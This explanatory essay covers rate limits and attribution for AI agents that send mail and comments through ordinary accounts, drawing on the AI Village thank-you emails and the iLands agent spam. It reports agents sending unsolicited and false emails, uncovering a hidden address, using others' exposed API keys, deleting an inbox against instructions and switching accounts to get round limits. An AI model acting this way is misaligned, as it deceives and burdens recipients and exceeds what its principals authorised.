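# Rate limits and attribution for AI agents that act through ordinary accounts

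## How a flood of permitted messages differs from a break-in

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, such as sending mail or editing a web page, without a person approving each one. Many agents now act on the internet through ordinary accounts, which someone obtained in the normal way and which have valid login details and no special powers. An agent with a Gmail address can write to anyone whose address it finds, and one with an account on GitHub, where many programmers keep and discuss their code, can comment on strangers' projects.

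An AI agent acting through an ordinary account can do harm without breaking into anything. A *flood* is a large number of actions that the service permits individually but that together burden the people or systems receiving them. An *intrusion* is getting into a system or data by defeating or evading an access rule. Passwords and virus scanners deal with intrusion. The basic tools against floods are the rate limit, a rule that refuses or delays actions beyond a set number in a set time, and attribution, which means establishing which agent took an action, who ran it and on whose authority.

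Three parties besides the agent are involved in sending messages. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the agent. The *principal* is whoever the agent acts for. These are often the same, but if a shop hires a marketing firm whose agent writes to the shop's customers, the firm is the operator and the shop is the principal. The *platform* is the service whose accounts the agent uses. The recipients may never have dealt with any of them.

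### The AI Village's thank-you emails

All of these parties appear in one small and unusually well-documented case. Sage, an American non-profit, runs AI Village, a project in which agents built on different companies' models share a group chat and work towards a goal, usually a new one each week. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, every agent gets its own computer with internet access, a GitHub account and an account on Google Workspace, which is Gmail and related services sold to organisations. These are ordinary accounts, and Google and GitHub are the platforms. Sage is the operator, and it is also the principal because the agents serve its own research. The project gives its agents access to the outside world on purpose. Tekofsky argues in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that standard tests, which put a model through narrow tasks in controlled conditions,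 don't show what an agent does with a computer, an internet connection and an open-ended goal.

On 22 December 2025, Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, gave the ten agents then taking part a holiday goal of doing as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it. The project's page on that week, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), includes his full message. Several agents responded by sending thank-you emails to programmers, teachers and bloggers. On the first day, the Anthropic models Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku sent 11 and 24 emails respectively. Few recipients confirmed that they appreciated them. The agents did carefully verify that Gmail had shown its "Message sent" notice and that the email was in the Sent folder.

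The total number of unsolicited emails is uncertain. AI Digest puts it at "hundreds". Its day-by-day account reaches 157 acts by Christmas Day, but an AI model wrote that account, the page carries a warning about possible inaccuracies, and it is unclear whether the 157 acts were by one agent or all of them. The same account includes one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

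On Christmas morning Claude Opus wrote to three well-known programmers, at 10:14, 10:28 and 10:43. The third was Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, who posted the email on the social network Bluesky with a furious, profane reply. The programmer Simon Willison then investigated how the message had come about. Willison (2025) recounts in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* that the email carried the project's name and web address, which identified the operator. The chain of events was harder to trace, because he could not easily find the incident on the project's daily replay pages. Using his browser's developer tools, he saw that the page was loading what looked like full transcripts of the agents' activity in the background. He saved everything the page loaded into an archive file, searched it for Pike's name, and had a coding agent put the relevant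 entries in order.

The transcript entries showed that Claude Opus had found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It had then typed the address, subject and text into Gmail's normal compose window and clicked Send, about six minutes after the first entry. Willison could reconstruct this because Sage signs its agents' mail and publishes their transcripts, and few operators can be expected to do both. The signature still misled people because it named the model, and Willison saw comments from readers outraged at Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment.

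Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude agents had already tried that autumn to send about 300 messages to charities and game journalists within two weeks, first to promote a tool that checks eligibility for benefits and then to promote a puzzle game. Most of the messages contained false statements. After one charity, Heifer International, declined the tool, the agents told others that Heifer had validated it. They had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. Willison objected to agents sending unsolicited email to real people without human review, and his objection would apply even if the emails had been accurate.

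Two recipients of the Christmas emails complained. The programmer Dan Abramov asked the agent to tell the whole village that spamming people is not a kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote "Stop." Binksmith changed the agents' standing instructions to forbid unsolicited email, and on 26 December extended the ban to comments and code contributions on GitHub. He conceded that the change should have come sooner, but guessed that the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. Willison first thought that Sage should have disabled the mail accounts. He then realized that an agent with a browser could register for free webmail, so the agents would have needed an instruction anyway.

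Sage later added an approval step for messages to strangers. According to Binksmith, an agent must now submit the recipient and the text, and staff approve the message only if it offers the recipient substantial value. Replies to people who wrote first need no approval. The rule still depends on the agent's compliance, because a refusal is a prompt telling the agent not to send the message.

### Three permissions

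An intrusion breaks an access rule, so a single act is enough to make it wrong. An agent that guesses a password and opens one stranger's mailbox has intruded. Opening a second mailbox adds to the damage but does not change the kind of act. In the Village's case, no single message broke such a rule, because Gmail lets its users write to strangers, and a person might have sent any one of the thank-you notes.

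A flood of messages can do harm through its total volume even when no single message does. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) quotes a study by Claudine Gartenberg and colleagues of the journal *Organization Science*, where submissions rose by 42 per cent after the launch of ChatGPT. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to AI use. The senders were presumably people with AI tools, and the journal had invited submissions, but together the manuscripts strained a reviewing system that was already overloaded. Pike, by contrast, got only one email, and he objected to receiving a machine's thanks at all. Whether either harm is also unlawful is a separate question, which courts have had to settle case by case.

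Three permissions help sort such cases. The platform's permission covers what the account may do, and the principal's covers what the agent may do on the principal's behalf. The recipient's permission comes from whoever the action reaches, and it can have limits. For example, an editor who welcomes submissions has not agreed to receive an unlimited number. An intrusion lacks permission from the platform or from whoever else controls the system. In a flood, the platform permits every act, but the recipient either did not agree to receive such messages or did not agree to receive so many.

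Both a flood and a break-in can happen with or without the principal's permission. In the Village, the agents had permission, if only by default. Binksmith's kickoff message asked for quantity and variety without mentioning email, and the agents chose how to supply them. *Tech is overwhelming. Are AI agents the answer?* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes a clear case where permission was absent. Summer Yue, a head of safety at the technology company Meta, had tried out an agent on a test inbox, using the agent software OpenClaw. When she ran it on her main inbox, it lost the instruction to stop and ask her first and began deleting everything. The login was valid and the mail was her own, so this was not an intrusion, nor was it a flood, but she had plainly not authorised it.

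| Case | Platform's permission | Principal's permission | Recipient's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent opens a mailbox with a guessed password | Missing | Present or missing | Missing |
| The Village's thank-you emails | Present | Present until Binksmith withdrew it | Missing |
| Yue's agent deletes her mail | Present | Missing | Does not arise |
| A newsletter goes to people who signed up | Present | Present | Present |

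Outsiders have trouble seeing the middle column. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes an unsolicited email from an agent on the platform iLands. The email was polite and open about coming from an AI, but he could not tell whether a person had used software to approach him or the software had approached him on its own. He asked who gets to take up the recipient's attention. Asking the agent would not settle much. *Agents of Chaos*, a research report on agent behaviour, documents repeated cases in which agents misrepresented what humans had intended and authorised.

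### Why the usual security checks find nothing

A password check would not have stopped the email to Pike, because the agent had the right login details for an account Sage had set up for it. A malware scanner searches attachments and links for harmful code, but the message contained only six paragraphs of praise, a signature and a notice that the sender was an AI system. Exploit detection looks for input that makes software do something its designers did not intend, and the agent had used the Send button as intended. Each of these checks compares a single act with a rule about acts of that kind. The comparison does not include how many similar messages were sent elsewhere or whether the recipient wanted them, so a more sensitive scanner would make no difference.

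Spam filters come closer, since they are meant to estimate whether a message is unwanted. DSHR's Blog describes three decades of an arms race between filters and spammers. But a filter works best when thousands of messages resemble each other, and agents can write each one from scratch. The copy that Pike posted carries Gmail's "Inbox" label, so the filter had let it through. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, describes a newer genre of promotional email that is also written individually. Someone tells an AI to find 500 writers or video makers, compose a customised message to each, and send them all from that person's own account. The messages praise obscure corners of the recipient's work. A filter that blocked all messages like these would also block sincere letters from admirers.

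### What a thousand messages cost

DSHR's Blog explains that any flood works when making a request takes less effort than dealing with it. The post's author had encountered the problem while designing LOCKSS, a system libraries use to preserve digital publications. Its designers worried about attacks consisting only of "large numbers of ostensibly valid service requests", and proposed making the requester invest more effort than the responder at every stage.

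Ordinary correspondence used to meet that condition automatically, because a letter takes longer to write than to read. Agents change this, as a simple calculation shows. Assume that a recipient needs one minute to open, identify and delete an unsolicited message, and that an hour of the recipient's time is worth $30. A thousand messages then take 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours, which costs $500, or 50 cents a message. Any sender who spends less than 50 cents on each message costs others more than it spends.

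Binksmith puts the Village's running costs on the order of $10,000 a month for more than 15 agents that each work 20 hours a week. With 15 agents, that is about 1,300 agent-hours a month, or $7.70 per agent-hour. Claude Opus sent its Christmas emails about 15 minutes apart, so each cost about $1.90. Only the order of magnitude is meaningful, because the running costs date from later, when the project was larger. One of the table's other two rows assumes a person who spends ten minutes on each email at the same $30 an hour, and the other assumes an agent whose text goes straight to a mailing script at one cent a message.

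| How the sender works | Sender's cost per message | Sender's cost for 1,000 | Recipients' cost for 1,000 | Recipients' cost per dollar the sender spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes each email | $5.00 | $5,000 | $500 | $0.10 |
| An agent clicks through Gmail, as in the Village | $1.90 | $1,900 | $500 | $0.26 |
| An agent writes and a script sends | $0.01 | $10 | $500 | $50 |

By the numbers in the middle row, Sage surprisingly spent more on its emails than they cost the people who read them, which supports Binksmith's guess about wasted time. This is because the agents worked through the screen and, as Willison noticed, spent a lot of time deciding which buttons to click. Agents don't have to work this way. One of the Village's agents runs on a model that cannot process images, so Sage gave it a script for using Gmail by typed command. Moving from the second row to the third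 therefore takes no new technology, and it changes the ratio by a factor of almost 200.

The result does not depend much on the one-minute assumption. If a thousand recipients each delete the message after five seconds, they lose about 83 minutes in total, or $42, which is still four times what the scripted sender paid. The gap is wider when the material is harder to judge. DSHR's Blog cites Raphael Wimmer, a researcher at the University of Regensburg, who used an AI tool to write up an experiment he had never performed in 54 seconds. A reader may have to go well past the abstract to tell such a paper from a real one.

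A flood of messages takes perhaps a minute from each of many people who do not know each other, and none of them has much reason to spend an afternoon pursuing the sender over it. The sender also needs very few responses. If a thousand messages cost $10 to send, the sender makes a profit when just one recipient pays $11, even if the other 999 ignore or hate the message.

### Cases that mix the two

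Some cases have features of both a flood of permitted messages and a break-in. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, September 2026) describes agents, apparently built by OpenAI, that independent researchers had been tracking since finding the agents' posts on a German wiki. One researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found that the agents had searched the open web for exposed API keys, the passcodes software uses to identify itself to an online service. They had then used these keys to pull figures from an FBI crime-statistics site. Somebody had left one of the keys on an obscure code-sharing page.

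The agents intruded when they used keys issued to other people, even though the statistics they queried were public. Requiring a key is an access rule, and the first query broke it. The researchers concluded that the agents had hacked no private database and had only got around restrictions on bots, with keys that almost anyone could have acquired. That is a fair account of the damage, but a key that is easy to find has not necessarily been lent by its owner. Using someone else's key also corrupts attribution, because a service that identifies users by key will attribute the agent's requests to the key's owner.

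The same agents also seem to have caused something more like a flood. DeGraff linked them to an incident at Vanderbilt University, where agents had requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. Those requests wrote the agents' crime-data queries, including one user's key, into a log that anyone could read. Anyone may request a public web page, so each visit was permitted, and only the number of visits was a problem.

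Claude Opus's way of finding Pike's address falls just short of a break-in. GitHub users can leave their email address off their profiles, but the ".patch" trick still reveals it. The trick breaks no access rule, because GitHub serves that page to anyone who requests it. The agent did bypass the preference a person expresses by leaving the address off, but that concerns the recipient's permission, not the platform's.

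### Newsletters, petitions and first letters

A newsletter can go to a million people, and a petition can put ten thousand signatures in front of one official. If any large number of permitted messages counts as a flood, both would seem to qualify, and any control on floods could restrict them too.

Consent matters as well as volume. People who subscribe to a newsletter have asked for it and can unsubscribe. A columnist in The Irish Times distinguished between requested and unrequested mail when clearing more than 110,000 unread emails, some 60 per cent of which were mailing lists, marketing or otherwise irrelevant to her. She unsubscribed from the genuine lists she no longer needed and sent whatever she had never signed up for to the junk folder. She also deleted too freely and lost reminders for an event she wanted to attend. A limit based only on the number of messages would likewise block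 wanted messages, on a larger scale.

The number of signatures on a petition matters because each one represents a person who chose to sign. An official who accepts petitions has agreed to hear from those people. If one operator's agents produced ten thousand signatures, the count would be worthless as a measure of public support, even if every account behind it were valid.

A first message from a stranger is harder to classify. The recipient hasn't agreed to receive it, but that alone doesn't make it abusive, since the same is true of job enquiries and fan letters. Sloan, despite his irritation, calls cold emails "totally fine" so long as they are sincerely personal or sincerely impersonal. The recipient's permission therefore has to include what people in that position would normally tolerate, which depends partly on the sender having made some effort. The founder of DB Pro, a software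 product, heard from two agents in August 2026 and suggested rules along these lines. The message should say that an agent wrote it, the agent should stop after one message unless the person replies, and it should approach only people whom its owner would have contacted personally. The last rule leaves some of the effort with the sender, but outsiders can't enforce it because only the owner knows who those people are.

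### The ninety-day forecast

In February 2026 Nikita Bier, then head of product at the social network X, predicted that within 90 days iMessage, phone calls and Gmail would be so full of spam and automation that they would "no longer be usable in any functional sense", and that there would be no way to stop it. The Hans India's *X Product Head Warns Spam Could Make Calls, Messages and Emails “Unusable”* reports his argument that mass outreach had previously taken technical skill, and that OpenClaw, the software Yue had used, removed that barrier for "every person who wants to make $50/day". The newspaper was doubtful because mail and phone companies keep improving their filters and regulators were tightening the rules on automated calls.

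The 90 days ended in May. On May 13, Sloan reported a sharp increase in AI-written promotional email, some of it for small commercial projects and some for hobbies. This is close to the mechanism Bier had described, in which individuals rather than spam companies send the messages. But Sloan still used email despite its rising "noise floor", and he gave advice on writing cold emails, which suggests he didn't consider the channel unusable. His report covers one person's inbox and is no evidence about phone calls or iMessage.

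Bier was wrong about the date and the severity, at least for email, but closer to right about the direction. The growth did not stop in May. By September, Koebler (2026) was reporting in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* on iLands, whose agents did useless tasks and then begged for money. Yet Kgomo, who received an iLands email that same month, read it closely enough to consider its advice.

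## How a rate limit counts and refuses

A platform sets a rate limit by choosing a maximum number of actions, a period of time and a *limit key*, which is what the rule counts actions by, such as an agent, an account or a recipient. Suppose for now that the key is a single account.

The platform also has to choose a method of counting, and the choice matters most for bursts. An AI agent sent the blogger behind AI Weirdness six messages within a minute, which people don't usually do. A limit of 100 messages an hour would have let all six through, whatever the method. A tighter limit might have stopped some of them, depending on the method.

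### Counting in windows

The simplest method is the *fixed window*. The platform keeps one counter per account and resets it to zero at the start of every hour. Each message adds one, and once the counter reaches the limit, the platform refuses further messages until the next hour. This takes almost no memory, but it allows bursts around the reset. With a limit of 100 an hour, an agent can send 100 messages between 9:59 and 10:00 and another 100 between 10:00 and 10:01 without breaking the rule. Arcjet's *Rate-limiting algorithms compared*, a guide from a software vendor, gives twice the limit as the worst case.

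A *sliding window* has no boundary because it always covers the last 60 minutes. In the exact version, the platform logs the time of every message it accepts. When a new message arrives, the platform deletes entries older than an hour, counts the rest, and accepts the message if the count is below 100. The log grows with traffic, so a busy service has to store and count many entries.

The *sliding window counter* approximates the log with two numbers, the count for the previous clock hour and the count so far for the current one. It assumes that the previous hour's messages were evenly spread:

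estimated count = previous hour's count × share of that hour still within the last 60 minutes + current hour's count

For example, at 10:15, three quarters of the hour from 9:00 to 10:00 still falls within the last 60 minutes. If an account sent 80 messages in that hour and 30 since, the estimate is 80 × 0.75 + 30 = 90, so the next message passes.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for other people's websites, explains why it chose this method in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*. Its storage system could only read, write and increment a number, but the leaky bucket described below needed several steps at once. According to Scrimba's *Sliding window algorithms*, a teaching page, Cloudflare checked the approximation on 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, and the result differed from an exact count's for only 0.003 per cent of requests. In the boundary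 test, Scrimba's fixed window passes 200 requests, the log 100 and the counter 101.

Even an exact sliding window permits 100 messages in one minute followed by 59 minutes of silence.

### Counting with buckets

Bucket methods set the size of a burst separately from the long-run rate. In a *token bucket*, each account has an imaginary bucket that holds up to b tokens, and each token pays for one action. (These tokens have nothing to do with the pieces of text that language models process.) The bucket starts full and refills at r tokens an hour. When a message arrives, the platform first updates the number of tokens:

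tokens = min(b, tokens + r × elapsed time)

The elapsed time is the time since the last update, and the minimum stops an idle account from accumulating more than b tokens. If the bucket now holds at least one token, the platform removes one and sends the message. Otherwise, it refuses the message.

A token bucket limits an account to b + rT actions in any period of length T, because the bucket holds at most b tokens when the period starts, gains at most rT during it, and loses one with each action. The bound holds whenever the period begins, so an account can't exceed it by timing its actions around a boundary. But b has to be small for the bound to help much. With b = 100 and r = 100 an hour, an account can still send 200 messages in an hour, although it can send the second hundred only as tokens arrive.

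In a *leaky bucket*, each message adds one unit of water, the water leaks out at rate r, and the platform refuses any message that would make the bucket overflow. The empty space corresponds to the tokens in a token bucket, so for the same b and r both methods accept the same messages. Some systems use the name for a queue that releases messages at a steady rate, which delays a burst instead of refusing part of it.

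The *generic cell rate algorithm*, or GCRA, is a variant of the leaky bucket that stores only a single time for each account. Engineers developed it for a type of telecommunications network called ATM. Let D be the time when the next message would be due if the account kept exactly to the steady rate of one message every 1/r hours. The platform accepts a message at time t if

t ≥ D − (b − 1)/r

and then sets D to max(t, D) + 1/r. If it refuses the message, D stays where it was. Let's Encrypt (2025), a non-profit that issues free security certificates for websites, rebuilt its rate limits around a "virtual scheduling algorithm from the mid-90s", a description that fits GCRA. It wanted to take load off its main database and be able to handle more than a billion active certificates.

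### The six emails

In this example, a token bucket holds up to three tokens (b = 3) and gains three an hour (r = 3). We assume that the agent that wrote to AI Weirdness used one account and sent its emails ten seconds apart.

| Email | Seconds after the first | Tokens available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.000 | Passes |
| 2 | 10 | 2.008 | Passes |
| 3 | 20 | 1.017 | Passes |
| 4 | 30 | 0.025 | Refused |
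| 5 | 40 | 0.033 | Refused |
| 6 | 50 | 0.042 | Refused |

The next whole token is available 20 minutes after the first email. GCRA gives the same result. After three emails, D is 60 minutes and (b − 1)/r is 40 minutes, so the platform accepts no more before minute 20. Over a day, the account can send at most 3 + 3 × 24 = 75 emails.

The limit halves the burst, but three emails still reach the same person within 20 seconds. It would also delay ordinary work. If someone's assistant had 20 replies to send, three would go out at once and the last five hours and 40 minutes later.

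### What the agent receives, and what it may do next

A web service that refuses a request for exceeding a limit normally answers with HTTP status 429, "Too Many Requests". It can add a Retry-After field, which gives the number of seconds to wait. For the fourth email above, that would be 1,170 seconds, or 19.5 minutes.

Not every service does this. GitHub uses either 429 or 403, the code for a forbidden action. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of how web services fail when agents use them, describes a vendor that returns a bare 400, the code for a faulty request, so client software may try to fix a request that had nothing wrong with it. An agent that works through Gmail's ordinary web page, as the AI Village's agents did, gets no code and has to read a notice such as "You have reached a limit for sending email."

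In many systems the refusal never reaches the model, because the *harness*, the program that runs the model and carries out its actions, handles it first. The harness in the *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), a test of AI models on financial research, retries up to eight times after a 429. It waits longer before each retry to give the service time to recover, and adds a random amount to each wait so that many refused programs don't all retry at the same moment.

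Even this may not be long enough. If the first wait is one second and each later wait doubles, the eight waits add up to 255 seconds, and the harness gives up on the fourth email about 15 minutes before the next token arrives. Retrying quickly is worse. An agent that retried its fourth email every ten seconds would make more than a hundred useless requests before that token arrived. GitHub warns that it may ban software that keeps sending requests while rate limited.

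Retries can also produce duplicates. A 429 normally means the service did not carry out the action, so repeating it later is safe. If a request to send an email times out, the email may or may not have gone. Some services accept an *idempotency key*, a label that lets them recognise a repeated request and not carry it out twice. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave OpenAI models a valid key and a spare one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the spare was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time.

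The agent may also try another tool, which is harder on recipients because the action can then go through. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes harnesses that automatically fall back to another tool when the preferred one hits a rate limit. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a harness that, when it reaches an AI company's limit on model use, waits if the delay is a minute or less and switches or stops if it is longer. If a paid plan has run out, the harness goes to the next account and then to a backup.

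That is sensible for an operator with two paid accounts for the same model. With two mail accounts, it would let the agent in the example send all six emails within the minute, three from each. Agents may learn the habit in training. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains and tests agents on unreliable tools. Each call has a 5 per cent chance of a rate-limit error, and the agents have alternative tools that lead to the same result. In its retail tasks, an agent that can't look up a product by number can harmlessly look it up by name. It is not known whether the habit carries over to sending mail.

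### How current agents respond to refusals

The best measurements so far suggest that capable models usually stop when an error message plainly states that they have reached a limit. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, on 24 tasks in which one action failed with a rate-limit error. Each model tried each task three times with each version of the error text. The models had the tools for each task but no clock, and they had to repeat the failed call to finish the task.

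| Error text | Tasks completed, average of five models |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59% |
| A statement that the limit had been reached | 5% |
| The same statement, then "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| The same statement, then an instruction to wait a few seconds and repeat a named call | 88% |

Xu and Wu treat the low figures as a defect, since the agents gave up on tasks they could have finished, but a platform worried about floods of requests would welcome them. After the message "Wait before retrying.", an agent made only 0.37 further calls on average and then usually ended its turn. After the vague message, agents often tried again, so a platform that conceals the reason for a refusal may get more retries.

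The 88 per cent is less reassuring than it looks because the experiment enforced no wait, so the repeated call succeeded immediately. The agents had been told to wait a few seconds, but they had no means of doing so and called again without waiting. Under a real limit, many of those calls would have been refused again.

Results for smaller models are more mixed. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested models that anyone can download. After a temporary failure, such as a rate limit or a dropped connection, five of the six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37 per cent of cases, and one of the five never did. But the paper also cites *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), in which agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2 per cent of trials. The faults in that study included timeouts and missing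 tools but not rate limits.

Explaining a refusal seems to reduce repeated attempts, at least when the agent has broken a policy. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that blocks an agent's forbidden actions. The small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 denied actions, or 1.9 attempts per action. When the system told the model what was missing, this fell to 1.4. Across all the models tested, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719.

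A harness can retry a failed call even if the model doesn't. Woo and colleagues list several agent frameworks that can do this, including a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. Retrying also does little good while a limit stays in force. The simple repair programs in *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) completed none of the tasks with a persistent rate limit. To finish such a task, an agent would have to find another route, such as a second account. None of these experiments measured how often an agent would use one if a mail provider blocked it for hours.

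### Limits now in force

Google applies its daily limits on Workspace mail over a rolling 24 hours, which is a sliding window. An account that exceeds a limit can't send mail for up to 24 hours, but it can still receive it. For personal accounts, Google's *Limits for sending & getting mail* gives a range of one to 24 hours. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* describes a separate limit for creating content, such as comments, in addition to the general limit on requests.

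| What the platform counts | Published limit |
|---|---|
| Messages from a paid Workspace account | 2,000 a day |
| Messages from a trial Workspace account | 500 a day |
| Recipients of a Workspace account's mail | 10,000 a day, of whom 3,000 may be outside the organisation |
| Different outside addresses a Workspace account writes to | 2,000 a day |
| Messages from a personal Gmail account | 500 a day |
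| Content-creating requests on GitHub | 80 a minute and 500 an hour |
| All requests to GitHub's REST API by a logged-in user | 5,000 an hour |

These limits are far above the AI Village's activity. Claude Haiku's 24 thank-you emails on the first day come to just over 1 per cent of a paid account's allowance of 2,000. An agent sending six emails a minute would need about five and a half hours to reach that allowance, which is almost 27 times the daily maximum of 75 in the token-bucket example. The published limits can stop a runaway script, but they still let an agent send unwanted email to a few hundred people in a morning.

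Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts by primary domain, so 2,500 messages from a company's main address and 2,500 from its promotions address make the company a bulk sender. The threshold is not a cap, but a sender who reaches it keeps that status permanently. Bulk senders must set up technical checks that tie their mail to their domain, and their marketing messages must let people unsubscribe with one click.

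Google's *Email sender guidelines* also tell senders to keep the share of their mail that recipients report as spam below 0.1 per cent and never let it reach 0.3 per cent. If 5,000 messages arrive in one day, that means five and 15 reports. Unlike the sending caps, this ceiling depends on whether people wanted the mail. A sender who crosses it can still send, but more of the mail fails to reach the inbox, and bulk senders lose Google's help with delivery problems. The guidelines cover only mail to personal Gmail accounts, not to work accounts on Workspace.

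Gmail also has quotas for each sending domain and IP address, but its guidelines don't give their sizes. A mail server that exceeds one typically gets error 4.7.28. Google advises senders to stop for at least ten minutes, then resume with a single connection. It also advises against sending in bursts.

GitHub's content limit includes actions on its website, so an agent gains nothing by clicking through pages instead of using the API. At 80 comments a minute, it would use up the hourly allowance in just over six minutes. By returning every hour, it could still post 12,000 comments a day, unless it reached one of GitHub's other limits. For its general request limit, GitHub reports how many requests remain and when the count resets, which suggests a fixed window. It offers no way to check the content limit, and it can impose secondary limits for reasons it doesn't disclose. Withholding this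 information makes it harder for abusive agents to stay just below the limits, but it also keeps well-behaved agents from planning their work as easily.

### Requests, recipients and weights

Agents send requests in a different pattern from people. Zuplo, which sells software for managing traffic to web services, describes agents that make 10 to 50 calls within seconds and then sit idle for minutes. It gives no measurements and has a commercial interest, but bursts like these would make a per-minute limit hard to set. A limit low enough to stop abuse will interrupt ordinary jobs, while a higher one allows an agent to work just below it for 24 hours, which no person would do.

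Zuplo recommends combining a short-term limit with a longer-term quota and adding a *circuit breaker*, which catches retry loops early by blocking an agent that repeats the same request too often within a short period. Zuplo's example ignores the contents of the request, so it could also block a legitimate job that sends many different messages through the same address on a server.

A second difficulty is that one request can reach many people or cover many files. A message sent through Gmail's API can have up to 500 recipients. If Google counted only messages, an account sending 2,000 a day could make 1,000,000 deliveries. Google also caps outside recipients at 3,000, a limit that six messages with 500 outside recipients each would reach. In GitHub's storage for large files, one request covers 100 files by default, so the limit of 3,000 requests a minute for logged-in users permits 300,000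 files a minute.

The platform can also give each action a weight. In a token bucket, an action of weight w uses w tokens instead of one, and the total weight in any period T still can't exceed b + rT. GitHub does something like this. It counts most requests that read data as one point and most that change it as five, with a limit of 900 points a minute on any one REST endpoint, the address for a particular function. That allows 900 reads or 180 changes a minute. Zuplo suggests setting the weight by the amount of text that a language model has to process. Both schemes mainly address the load on the service, but a mail provider could set weights by the burden on recipients, such as one token for a reply and ten for each recipient who had never written to the sender.

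| Job | Requests | Recipients | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 replies to customers who wrote first | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 separate emails to strangers | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |
| One email to 200 strangers | 1 | 200 | 2,000 |
| One accurate email to a stranger | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| One false email to a stranger | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Counting requests treats the mass mailing the same as a single letter. Counting recipients fixes that, but it counts a customer waiting for an answer the same as a stranger who never asked to be contacted. The weights distinguish the two, and a mail provider could apply them because it can see who has written to whom.

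The last two rows don't differ in any column. When the Village's agents falsely told charities that Heifer International had validated their tool, each email counted as much toward the sending limit as a true one would have. To count false emails more heavily, Google would have had to read each message and check whether its claim was true.

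## What to count: the agent, its operator or the recipient

The limits described so far mostly count messages by sending account. This is convenient for platforms, which already keep records by account, but a flood can also come from thousands of accounts that each send very little. People who received email from iLands, the agent service that Kgomo and Koebler wrote about, experienced such a flood in September 2026.

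### How iLands agents pay their way

The start-up PawLogic launched iLands in late July 2026. A user downloads a free app and describes a character, and the service creates an agent with its own memory, goals and balance of tokens, the service's internal currency. According to PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026), an agent spends tokens whenever it reasons, communicates or uses a tool, and goes dormant when it runs out. It can earn more by working for people or other agents.

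It is hard for an agent to earn enough to keep running. Lider's *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna* (2026), a Croatian magazine article whose title means "How to kill an AI agent in less than two weeks", describes an agent called Lelo that sold jokes and caricatures. A thousand tokens are worth about a dollar. Lelo started on 1 October with 5,000 tokens, earned another 1,050 over 11 days, and spent them all in that time. It used about 55 cents' worth of tokens a day and earned less than 10 cents. At that rate, a $25 job for a stranger would have kept it running for another 45 days, which helps explain why so many iLands agents looked for customers by email.

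According to Koebler, the agents wrote to journalists, lawyers and academics, among others. One offered to fact-check an article for $20, and another offered to describe what it saw on surveillance cameras left exposed on the internet. TecnoAndroid's *iLands* also lists administrators of Mastodon, a social network of many small, volunteer-run communities. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the freelance writer Ernie Smith says he got more than a dozen offers in three days to do his research for him, at around $25 each. Mint (2026), relaying a report in *Nature*, describes an agent that asked the Australian researcher Adrian Barnett for data on possibly fraudulent papers. The agent said it was an AI and promised not to share the data, but Barnett declined because he didn't know where the data would end up.

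Jeff Sebo, who studies the ethics of AI at New York University, gave three different counts of the emails he received. He wrote on X that there had been at least 30. He then told Koebler, whose article appeared on 15 September, that he had first noticed them on the 9th and had received about 40 over the past week. The *Nature* report of 25 September gives his count as more than 50 in one week. The first two look like a running total at different moments in the same week. The third may be that week's final count or may describe a later week, so it would be wrong to add the numbers together. The rates are similar, at almost six a day for 40 emails from 9 to 15 September and just over seven a day for 50 in a week.

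Kaixin Tang, PawLogic's founder, apologised to Sebo and said that the company had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". Nobody outside PawLogic has confirmed this, but it is plausible. Nearly all the emails began with Sebo's research on AI consciousness, and an agent searching for someone who might care about agents would find his name quickly. The founder of DB Pro attracted two agents with one comment in a discussion of more than a thousand on the programmers' site Hacker News, and each could have found it without knowing about the other. One agent, from iLands, offered research on his competitors, while the other criticised his prices and offered help with marketing.

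Tang said that iLands had added a way to unsubscribe, and Koebler confirmed that recipients could use it to stop all iLands email. Three other controls were still under review: rate limits, a way for people to stop an agent from contacting them, and *cross-agent deduplication*, which would keep several agents from making the same approach to the same person. iLands already had spam filters and rules for its agents, but its co-founder Lijin Chen conceded to *Nature* that these could not guarantee good behaviour.

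It is unclear whether the three controls have since taken effect, but some unsolicited email continued. Lider also followed an agent called Kaja, which its user created in mid-September, around the time of Tang's apology. Kaja wrote unprompted to two Slovenian companies, offering to design their video surveillance signs, and neither replied.

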